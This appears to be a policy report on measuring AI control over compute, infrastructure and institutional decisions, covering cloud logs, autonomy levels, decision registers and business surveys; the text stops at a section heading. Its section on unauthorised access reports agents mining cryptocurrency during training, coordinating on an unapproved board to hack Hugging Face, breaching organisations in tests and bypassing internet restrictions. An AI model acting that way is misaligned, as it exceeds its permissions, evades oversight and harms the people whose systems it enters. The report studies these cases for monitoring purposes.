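The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the compute in operation if installation took three months, or 51% if it took six. Much of the rest probably serves smaller developers or runs systems that few people would call agents. At Meta, for example, outside analysts thought about half the AI compute in mid-2025 was used to choose which adverts and posts people see.

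The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The owners could therefore cut off the models that run on their chips, though they would lose the rent. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity in SpaceXAI's data centres. This concentration of ownership matters more to whether a few people could gain power through AI than to whether an AI system could gain power itself.

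The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that "agentic inference capacity" grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for ordinary computing capacity. Agentic inference capacity is an estimate of how much work agents could do on the chips, taking into account the chips' memory and the connections between them. It doesn't measure how much the chips are used for agents.

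### How much compute do agents allocate?

Epoch AI's estimates are by company, so they can't show which decisions within a company an agent made. The count of about 30,000 agents working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform doesn't show this either, because one agent might be fixing a spelling mistake while another runs an experiment on hundreds of chips.

Anthropic has published one pair of figures that gives a rough upper limit. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, but the figure was 12% for research that AI itself carried out, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports. If the two percentages use the same definitions, they are linked by:

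0.06 = 0.12 × f + s × (1 − f)

Here f is the share of research compute that went to AI-conducted research, and s is the share of the remaining research compute that went to safety. Since s can't be negative, AI-conducted research used at most about half of the research compute. If s was 5%, f was about 14%. Anthropic must have had an estimate of f to calculate the 12%, so it could presumably publish one. Even that estimate would overstate how much compute agents allocate, because researchers may have fixed the budget and the list of experiments before any agent started.

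Costs provide another rough estimate. The Next Web describes a project in which nine Claude agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. If all 30,000 agents used compute at that rate around the clock, they would use almost $1.5 billion of it in a quarter, about a quarter of the $6 billion that Anthropic was reportedly on course to spend on compute in the second quarter of 2026. The true figure is probably much lower, since most agents edit code and don't run experiments. The calculation also includes both the compute that runs the agents and the compute they allocate, without separating the two.

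Outsiders are unlikely to improve on such guesses. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff for a report on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details would have helped competitors go faster. Publishing how much compute agents allocate, without saying what they used it for, would reveal much less than those details.

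### What a cloud provider records

Most agents obtain compute in the same way as a human employee:

1. A person or company opens an account with a cloud provider and supplies a name and a means of payment.
2. An administrator creates a credential, such as a secret key, and attaches a list of permitted actions to it.
3. The provider sets a quota for how many machines the account can run. The administrator may also set a budget.
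4. The agent uses the credential to ask for, say, eight machines.
5. The provider checks the credential and the quota, starts the machines and bills the account until somebody shuts them down.

The provider's log normally records which credential was used for each request, when, from what network address and for which machines, and the bill shows how long those machines ran. An analyst could divide the compute that agents requested by the account's total to find the agents' share.

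But the log shows which credential was used, not who used it. If an engineer lends her key to an agent, every machine the agent starts will appear under her name. A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own credential. Some researchers also want agents to carry identifiers that people outside the company can recognise. A provider also can't tell from the log whether a person approved the request, because approval usually happens in the customer's software.

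In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Saadé (2026) recommend recording where an agent's actions originate, what it has authority to do and the circumstances in which it acts. This matters most when agents give work to one another. If a manager asks one agent for a sales forecast, and that agent asks a second, which rents 50 machines, the log contains only the last request. An investigator would need the whole chain of requests to find out whether anyone had authorised 50 machines. Tang and Saadé also want organisations to keep reviewing an agent's permissions and be able to withdraw them, since its behaviour can change after it receives them.

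On the large cloud platforms, a budget by default sends a warning but doesn't shut down the machines, and billing data can arrive hours after the spending. An agent with a large quota could therefore run up a big bill before anyone read the warning. Auditors should record an agent's quota as well as its spending, just as they would record the unspent balance in its wallet.

### From monitoring equipment to operating it

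What an AI system is allowed to do with physical infrastructure matters more than how much equipment it is connected to. The table sorts some documented cases by how much control the AI system has.

| Level | What the AI system does | Case | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reads data and reports on it | Genie, software that California's grid operator planned in 2025 to test on outage reports | The operator manages the grid for about 80% of the state |
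| Advising | Recommends actions that people carry out | Google's data-centre cooling software in 2016 | Up to 40% less energy used for cooling |
| Acting within limits | Carries out actions inside fixed bounds | Google's cooling software from 2018; Tesla's Autobidder at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia | About 30% less energy used for cooling; 150 megawatts |
| Acting alone | Acts with no person approving or watching each action | Waymo's driverless taxis | More than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026 |

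Google gave its cooling software more control because operators found that carrying out its recommendations for pump and chiller settings took too much effort. The later version took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose new settings itself. It discarded low-confidence options, a separate local system checked the rest against safety limits, and operators could return to the older controls at any time. Google accepted smaller savings to keep these safeguards.

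Electricity grids have long relied on automatic equipment that disconnects a faulty line within a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to approve. These devices follow fixed rules, so counting automatic actions is a poor way to measure AI's control, as it is in algorithmic trading. Autobidder, by contrast, uses a mixture of machine learning and conventional calculation to forecast prices and decide when the Hornsdale battery should offer to store or supply power. But Australia's market operator chooses every five minutes which offers to accept, and it can order a battery to behave differently.

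TM Forum, a telecom industry association, rates networks from level 0, which staff run by hand, to level 5, which is fully autonomous. In 2025 Deutsche Telekom announced an AI agent that finds faults in its mobile network and can start to correct them, for example by reallocating capacity. Companies' ratings could become a useful indicator if somebody independent checked them, because companies have an incentive to overstate their ratings to look modern to investors. The ratings would also need to cover how readily staff could regain control of a network. In July 2022 a mistake by staff at Rogers, a Canadian network, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day, and engineers struggled to reach the equipment because their own access ran through the failed network. No AI was involved, but a company trying to take a network back from an AI system could face the same obstacle.

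Waymo's taxis are at the top of the ladder, yet people could take them off the road quickly. California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and Cruise halted its driverless service across the country within days. Passengers could take another taxi. Waymo is also still very small. By September 2025 its cars had driven a total of about 127 million miles without a human driver, roughly 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year.

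Cars that usually drive without human help may still need it in an emergency. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff so many requests to confirm what to do at junctions that staff took longer to reply, and some cars stopped in the road. A count of requests per thousand miles on a normal day would have made the fleet look almost independent of its staff.

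In December 2025, security agencies from the US, Australia and five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the valves in a water plant. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also suggest sending data out of the plant to the AI system, so that it doesn't need permanent access to the plant. An operator that followed this advice could use AI to monitor and advise throughout the plant without letting it operate anything. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose skills, which would make it harder to return to manual operation even if the AI were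 easy to disconnect.

### Apollo Research's framework as an inventory

An operator needs a list of its AI systems before it can place them on the ladder. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research offer a way to draw one up in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They consider it too early to base rules on what a model is capable of or inclined to do, because researchers can't yet measure either well enough. Their framework instead covers three things that the operator decides:

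- The deployment context is the system's intended use together with the environment in which it operates.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to it.
- Permissions are the authorisations it has to use those affordances.

For each system, the operator asks whether the context is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems. The operator then removes any affordance the task doesn't need, considers everything the remaining ones would make possible, and grants only the permissions the task requires. Stix and colleagues also warn that more advanced AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

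The table applies this to a hypothetical electricity company with 2,000 remotely operated switches.

| | Fault forecaster | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Control room, alongside other instruments | Power lines that supply homes, a hospital and a waterworks |
| Affordances | Can read sensor data | Has a credential that works on 400 switches |
| Permissions | May send alerts | May operate 40 switches that supply only homes |
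| How staff take it back | Ignore the alerts | Cancel the credential and send crews, in about three hours |

Suppose a company allows an AI agent to operate 40 of its 2,000 switches (2%) without approval, but the agent's credential works on 400 (20%). If only the agent's instructions forbid it to touch the other 360, including those that serve a hospital, the company is relying on the agent to obey. Engineers could prevent the agent from operating those 360 by issuing a credential that works only on the permitted 40. An indicator should report both percentages, and the time it takes to recover control, for the equipment whose failure would do the most harm.

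The inventory also helps detect what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could independently acquire, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control. People could create this state by granting more access each year, which the inventory would record. AI systems could also extend their own access, but someone would have to compare the inventory with the logs to notice. If the switching agent's credential worked on 400 switches in January and 430 in March, and nobody had approved the change, the company would need to find out how it happened.

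Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a state of vulnerability eventually, as systems improve and competition pushes organisations to use them in riskier places. They give no numerical probability. Their framework depends on operators knowing what they have connected, and operators are least likely to know about software that staff installed without telling anyone.

### Access that nobody authorised

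There is no estimate of how much compute AI systems hold without permission, but there is at least one reported case. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an agent that diverted some of its processors to mining cryptocurrency during training. When a firewall flagged the mining, the team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. They traced the activity to the agent only after comparing the times of the alerts with the agent's training records. Monitoring total compute use alone would not have revealed the diversion, because the processors were already running.

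In 2026 agents also reached other organisations' computers. The largest known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on 26 August. OpenAI also paused some training, as Ghaffary notes.

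METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. This narrow aim is weak evidence that the agents wanted lasting power, but they still took over systems they had no right to use.

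Anthropic's cases took longer to become public. Three of its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, but Anthropic didn't disclose the breaches until 30 July. One model's harmful code ran on 15 systems.

A later OpenAI case became public much sooner. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company may have improved its monitoring after July, or this incident may have been easier to spot. On 16 September it had promised to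 publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI.

These delays are a poor guide to how quickly companies usually notice such access, since they come only from cases that somebody eventually found. Better monitoring could raise the average delay for a while if it uncovered old breaches. Companies also have reasons to investigate before they publish, so the time to discovery and the time to disclosure need separate figures.

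Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic assesses its monitoring of agents by coverage, latency and escalation rate. Latency, or how long monitoring takes to respond, is the closest of the three to what the Hugging Face case exposed, but a company would learn little about a rare attack from an average over a billion routine decisions. It could learn more by adapting the planted-error test. A test agent would try to access a harmless machine that was officially off limits, and the company would record how long its monitoring staff took to notice, identify the agent and cut off its access.

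## How many decisions do institutions leave to AI?

A bank's software may approve or block millions of card payments a year, while its board makes only a handful of decisions about strategy. If every decision counted equally, card payments would make up almost the entire total, and AI would appear to run the bank. Anyone estimating how much institutions leave to AI must first decide which decisions should count for more.

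### Which decisions should count for more?

The control share weights each decision by its value, v, but value could mean the number of people affected, the money at stake or how hard the decision is to undo. Suppose an AI system at a bank checks every card payment, staff decide on mortgages and the board decides which branches to close.

- A card payment is worth £40 and affects one person, and a wrong decision takes ten minutes to undo.
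- A mortgage is worth £200,000 and affects a household of three, who would need 30 days to find another lender.
- A branch closure involves £2 million and affects 20,000 customers, and reopening the branch would take a year.

The last column of the table multiplies the people affected by the days it would take to undo the decision.

| | Decisions | People affected | Money at stake | Person-days to undo |
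|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments (AI) | 10 million | 10 million | £400 million | 69,000 |
| Mortgages (staff) | 5,000 | 15,000 | £1 billion | 450,000 |
| Branch closures (board) | 10 | 200,000 | £20 million | 73 million |
| **AI share** | **99.95%** | **98%** | **28%** | **0.1%** |

All four shares describe the same bank in the same year. A consumer regulator might reasonably choose the second, and a supervisor worried about losses might choose the third. The fourth comes closest to measuring control, because people who can quickly undo a bad decision have not lost much control. An analyst who picked the weights after seeing the data could report almost any figure, so she should choose the weights in advance or publish all four shares.

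Weights also don't show when one decision governs others. Someone at the bank chooses how suspicious a payment has to look before the software blocks it, and that choice affects thousands of later payments. If a person sets this threshold and checks the results, the 99.95% mostly describes software carrying out her policy. If the AI system adjusts the threshold and nobody reviews the change, that adjustment matters more than the decision on any one payment. A careful count would list decisions that set rules separately from decisions that apply them.

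### The EU's record of moderation decisions

The best public record of automated decisions comes from social networks and online shops. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the platform must also send the statement to a public database "without undue delay". According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), each statement describes the content, the restriction and the grounds for it, which are either illegality or a breach of the platform's terms. The platform also states whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not at all automated.

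In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements about content moderation decisions from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or about nine million a day.

Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a site that regroups the official data, reports that a few marketplaces dominate the total number of decisions and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Most of the decisions therefore have little to do with what people may say online. Even 200 million removals a month would add up to 1.2 billion in six months, almost a third of the database. If Google relabelled those removals from partially to fully automated, the overall share of fully automated decisions could rise by more than 30 percentage points without any change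 in how Google made them.

The platforms' labels are also unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines all 630 million statements that eight of the largest social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, and Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although both describe extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation but reported making them on the day users posted the content, which the researchers find implausible.

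Platforms have had to use a common template for their transparency reports since July 2025. The European Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity content moderation practices* that the categories now match those in the database, so outsiders can check one source against the other. Trujillo and colleagues did this for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms, for which the two counts should be the same.

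| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, adverts | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube, other content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Two counts can have the same total but differ in how many decisions they label as automated. YouTube's two counts for adverts are almost identical, but the shares it marked as automated differ by 1.5 on the Cohen's h scale, which runs from 0 for identical shares to about 3.14 for 0% against 100%. Shares of 54% and 100%, for example, would also differ by 1.5.

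Researchers have reported these problems since at least 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that a significant fraction of the first 353 million statements was inconsistent, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes the same contradictions about automation at X, Facebook and Instagram. On a five-point scale, Trujillo and colleagues gave X the lowest possible score for its database entries but 4.67 for its reports. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two, which may be one cause of the contradictions. The label "partially automated" is also vague, because it could describe a moderator who reads every post that software flags or one who approves a thousand removals with a single click.

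Platforms must also report how well their automated systems work. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content, which would mean that its systems caught about one in 670 of the posts they should have caught. It reported 0.9996 for adverts. The gap suggests that YouTube calculated the two figures differently, and neither can be used to estimate how many wrong automated decisions go uncorrected.

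The most useful signal would be a change over several years at one platform whose two sources roughly agree. TikTok comes closest, since its automated share is fairly similar in both, though its counts differ. But the database covers only restrictions. Software also decides which posts to leave up and which to show first, and those decisions affect far more of what people see. A platform files no statement when its system ranks a post low if the post breaks no rule and nobody chose to restrict it.

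### What government registers record

Governments mostly list AI tools instead of decisions. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to record details including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, who built it and whether the use is "high-impact". For high-impact uses in full operation, they must also report on testing, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes and appeals.

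The form has no field for who makes the final decision, how many decisions the system handles or how often staff reject its output. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, such as sorting emails and generating code, so one entry may cover use by thousands of employees.

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130, perhaps because Brookings used a later and fuller version of the 2024 inventory. NASA reported 425 uses, an increase of roughly 2,260% according to FedScoop, which implies about 18 the year before. On Brookings' figures, NASA alone accounts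 for more than a quarter of the government's growth. Some of that growth is probably due to better reporting. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known are still pilots or in development.

The inventory's closest measure of control is its "high-impact" label. In 2024, agencies had to flag uses that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. In 2025, the test became whether the AI's output was "the principal basis" for an outcome, and 445 uses, or 12.3%, met it. Brookings found 32 uses that were flagged in 2024 but not in 2025, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be true of the threats FBI agents read, but if the software ranks a report so low that nobody reads it, the ranking determines what happens to that report.

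Agencies' inventories of their AI uses are often incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies' earlier inventories and told 15 agencies to correct or complete theirs.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to explain how and why they use algorithmic tools. It is mandatory for central government, but the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions where publishing could, for example, prejudice law enforcement or help people game the process. The number of records rose from 59 in May 2025 (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to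 136 from 73 bodies (Tesseract Academy, *Algorithmic transparency corpus*). Much of that increase came from clearing a backlog. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March. Their commitment to publish these records did not cover the public bodies attached to them.

UK records are more useful than US ones for judging how much control AI has, because they also describe the role of trained staff, as Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* notes. But each description comes from the body that runs the tool, and the ICO's findings on recruitment show that such accounts can be wrong.

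The Dutch register is the largest relative to the size of the country. On 5 June 2026, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 affiliated organisations. The register covers high-risk AI and "impactful algorithms", which a government letter to the lower house of parliament defines as those that have direct legal effects on people or influence how the government classifies them. Many of the registered algorithms are not AI in the usual sense. One is a decision tree, built from fixed rules, that helps health inspectors choose which new care providers to look at first.

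Amsterdam has published 69 algorithm descriptions in the register, Almelo six and Alkmaar none. Amsterdam is much bigger, but Alkmaar has over 100,000 residents and probably uses at least one algorithm that belongs in the register. When the finance ministry wrote to the Tweede Kamer in 2025, the tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 descriptions. In December 2024, Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) called the promise of a complete register by 2025 unachievable. One ministry told the Tweede Kamer in 2025 that it would need until the end of 2026 to add all its impactful algorithms.

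| Register | Latest count | What it shows about the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| US inventory | 3,611 uses | Only whether the agency thinks AI is the principal basis |
| UK standard | 136 records | The body's own account of what staff do |
| Dutch register | 1,450 descriptions | Depends on how fully the organisation describes human checks |

In all three, a tool that sorts 200 applications a year counts the same as one that sorts two million. Governments could fix this by adding three numbers to each entry: how many cases the tool handled in a year, how often staff departed from its output and how often an appeal changed the result. Most departments could get the number of cases from their case-management software. The rate at which staff departed from the output would have the same weakness as the override rate at the two bank branches, but auditors could still use a sudden fall to decide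 where to run a planted-error test.

### Credit, hiring, pricing and management

Companies have no equivalent duty to register their decision-making tools, so the evidence comes from lawsuits, surveys and firms that choose to publish figures. Upstart, a US company whose AI models assess borrowers for banks and credit unions, reported that it arranged 92% of its loans in the second quarter of 2025 without any work by its staff. This is one of the clearest figures any company publishes, but it covers only loans that went ahead and so leaves out everyone the model turned down. The lenders also still choose what kinds of borrower they accept.

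In hiring, AI often gathers the evidence and leaves the decision to a person. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and they made 12% more offers to applicants the AI had interviewed. Strictly counted, AI made none of these decisions, although the choice of interviewer changed who got a job.

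Very large totals can be just as hard to interpret. In a US lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its hiring software, Workday stated that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications. That figure doesn't separate rejections that followed an AI recommendation from those made by a fixed rule, such as a required qualification, or by a recruiter who had read the application.

In July 2025, Delta Air Lines told investors that AI was helping to set about 3% of its domestic fares and that it aimed for 20% by the end of the year. When US senators objected, Delta replied that its analysts oversee the system and that it does not use personal data to set individual prices. The 3% therefore measures, at most, how many pricing decisions Delta delegates to AI, not how much control the system has. To assess control, we would need Delta to disclose how often analysts change the system's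 prices, and whether they still could if it priced every seat on every flight.

Surveys of managers suggest much more delegation, but they are weaker evidence. Resume Builder, a careers website, asked 1,342 US managers in 2025 about their use of AI. About 60% said they used it to make decisions about their direct reports, including on pay, promotion and dismissal. More than one in five said they often let it decide without human input. Respondents to online surveys may not resemble managers in general, and letting AI decide could mean anything from having it choose whom to dismiss to having it word a review.

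Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, but nobody appears to do this regularly. Researchers have no agreed list of such decisions and would struggle to find out who made them. Board minutes record who approved a plan but seldom who thought of it, and companies have legal and commercial reasons to keep early drafts private. Even an explicit role for AI may reveal little about how much it decides. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system a vote on its board, but a chatbot that drafts the chief executive's strategy at another company may have more real authority without a vote.

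Data from AI companies have the opposite gap. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, covers both consumers and firms and rates how much autonomy users give Claude. But a conversation in which Claude recommends closing a factory doesn't show whether the company closed it, or whether its directors had already decided to.

Researchers could start with decisions that listed companies must announce, such as mergers, new chief executives and large closures. They could draw 200 at random each year and interview the people involved, in confidence, about who proposed the options, whether anyone examined an alternative and how far the outcome differed from an AI system's first recommendation. If ten of the 200 decisions were made mainly by AI, the estimated share would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. A sample of that size could detect a jump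 from 5% to 20%, but not a gradual rise from 5% to 7%. Directors might also refuse to take part, especially those who had relied on AI the most.

### Handing over personal judgement

Conversations with AI assistants are better evidence about individuals, since people often describe their decisions as they make them. *Who's in Charge?*, written partly by Anthropic employees, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that they believe false things about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own or act against their values. Following an assistant's advice doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. Neither does losing a skill such as map reading by relying on satellite navigation, if the person still gets where they want to go.

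A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated each relevant conversation from none to severe in three categories. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude wrote. The table gives the rates. The figure for severe action distortion comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

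| Category | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, which is why signs of harm can be more common than severe potential.

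Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people asked about personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average across all AI use would therefore hide most of the delegation that affects how people live.

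The rates are probably too low. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could miss a pattern of reliance in a user who asks Claude one day whether to leave her job and another day whether to leave her husband. It may also miss people who regretted following Claude's advice but never returned to say so. A model rated the conversations and sometimes misjudged them. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can still mean confusing moderate with severe. The figures may not apply to other assistants, which have different users and behave differently.

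The rise over time is harder to interpret. It comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, and it also appeared within the riskiest topics, so more questions about relationships don't fully explain it. But if better models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, personal conversations would make up more of the feedback even without anyone relying on Claude more.

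Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. People can't easily regret a belief they still hold in the way they can regret a message they sent. A survey that asked people whether their assistant was helping them make good decisions would therefore miss some of the people the assistant had misled most.

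The study also suggests how personal deference could spread to institutions. Before AI agents replace people at work, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If those who accept an assistant's judgements without much thought get more done, employers may promote them, and the assistant's judgements will have more influence on what the organisation does. Researchers could look for this by asking staff to write down their own view of a case before they see the AI's, then recording how often they change it and whether they were right to.

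## What can statistical agencies measure?

A national statistical agency can survey hundreds of thousands of businesses, choose them to represent the whole economy and repeat the questions for years. An experiment in which staff write down their own view before they see the AI's might cover a few dozen organisations. So far, agencies have mostly asked whether businesses use AI, which doesn't show who makes the decisions.

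### The US Census Bureau's question

The most up-to-date official figures on AI in US businesses come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). According to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper for the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), the sample contains about 1.2 million businesses with employees, divided into panels of about 200,000. Some 10% to 15% of each panel responds, or 20,000 to 30,000 businesses. The bureau publishes new results every two weeks.

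Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. The reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17%, probably mostly because of the new wording.

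The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share on the new question stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Reported AI use grew from about 4% in late 2023 to 10% two years later on the old question, and from 17% to 21% in about seven months on the new one. Joining the two series would instead show fivefold growth since late 2023.

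The measured rate of AI adoption also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers, so the average AI-using firm was about 1.8 times as large as the average firm. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%. The 78% figure came from asking senior executives about a list of technologies that included robots and autonomous vehicles.

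Many companies don't know whether they use AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares several years of Census Bureau surveys. In 2022, 5.2% of companies reported using AI and 24.6% didn't know whether they did, up from 6.7% who didn't know in 2018. The true share using AI in 2022 could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Highfill and Samuels suggest that the bureau might remove the "don't know" option, which would make AI use easier to track. But keeping it would help measure control, because a company that doesn't know whether it uses AI can't be supervising it.

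### The closest official question to delegation

The Census Bureau sometimes adds more detailed questions to the BTOS. The latest set ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). It covered 15 business functions, including purchasing, finance and human resources. Businesses could also report whether AI had performed a task that an employee used to do, supplemented an employee's work or introduced a new task.

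Of the firms that used AI, 44% said it supplemented employees' work and 10% (about 1.8% of all firms) said it had taken over a task. Of this second group, 71% said AI had taken over only "a small number" of tasks, so about 0.5% of all firms reported a moderate or large number.

Even these figures could overstate or understate delegation. An AI system that drafts every invoice has taken over a task, but a clerk may still check each one before it goes out. One that only "supplements" a manager's work may write the shortlist from which she always picks the first name. The grocer's answer would change when she first let her agent place orders, but not when she lost the ability to judge those orders.

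### How the EU and UK surveys compare

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use any of several AI technologies. In 2025, 20% did, up from 13.5% in 2024. One item on its list covers technologies that automate workflows or assist in decision-making. That item comes close to measuring control, but it doesn't distinguish software that acts by itself from software that advises a manager.

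*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares two official UK surveys. In the Office for National Statistics' 2023 survey of management practices, 20% of firms were using or testing AI, 20% were not using it and 60% considered it not applicable to them. In the science and technology department's 2024 survey, the corresponding shares were 19%, 30% and 51%. These are unweighted shares of the firms that replied, so they may not represent all UK businesses.

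| Survey | Businesses covered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US BTOS, second quarter of 2026 | Those with any employees | Use in the last two weeks, in any function | Just over 21% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Those with at least ten employees | Use of a listed technology | 20% |
| UK Office for National Statistics, 2023 | Firms that replied, unweighted | Using or testing AI | 20% |

The three results are almost identical largely by coincidence, since the surveys cover different years and sizes of business, and the UK figure includes firms that were only trying AI out. None of the surveys records how often a person approves, changes or reverses what the AI does. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that comparable data on delegated tasks and human overrides are "not yet available globally".

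### Where AI appears in the national accounts

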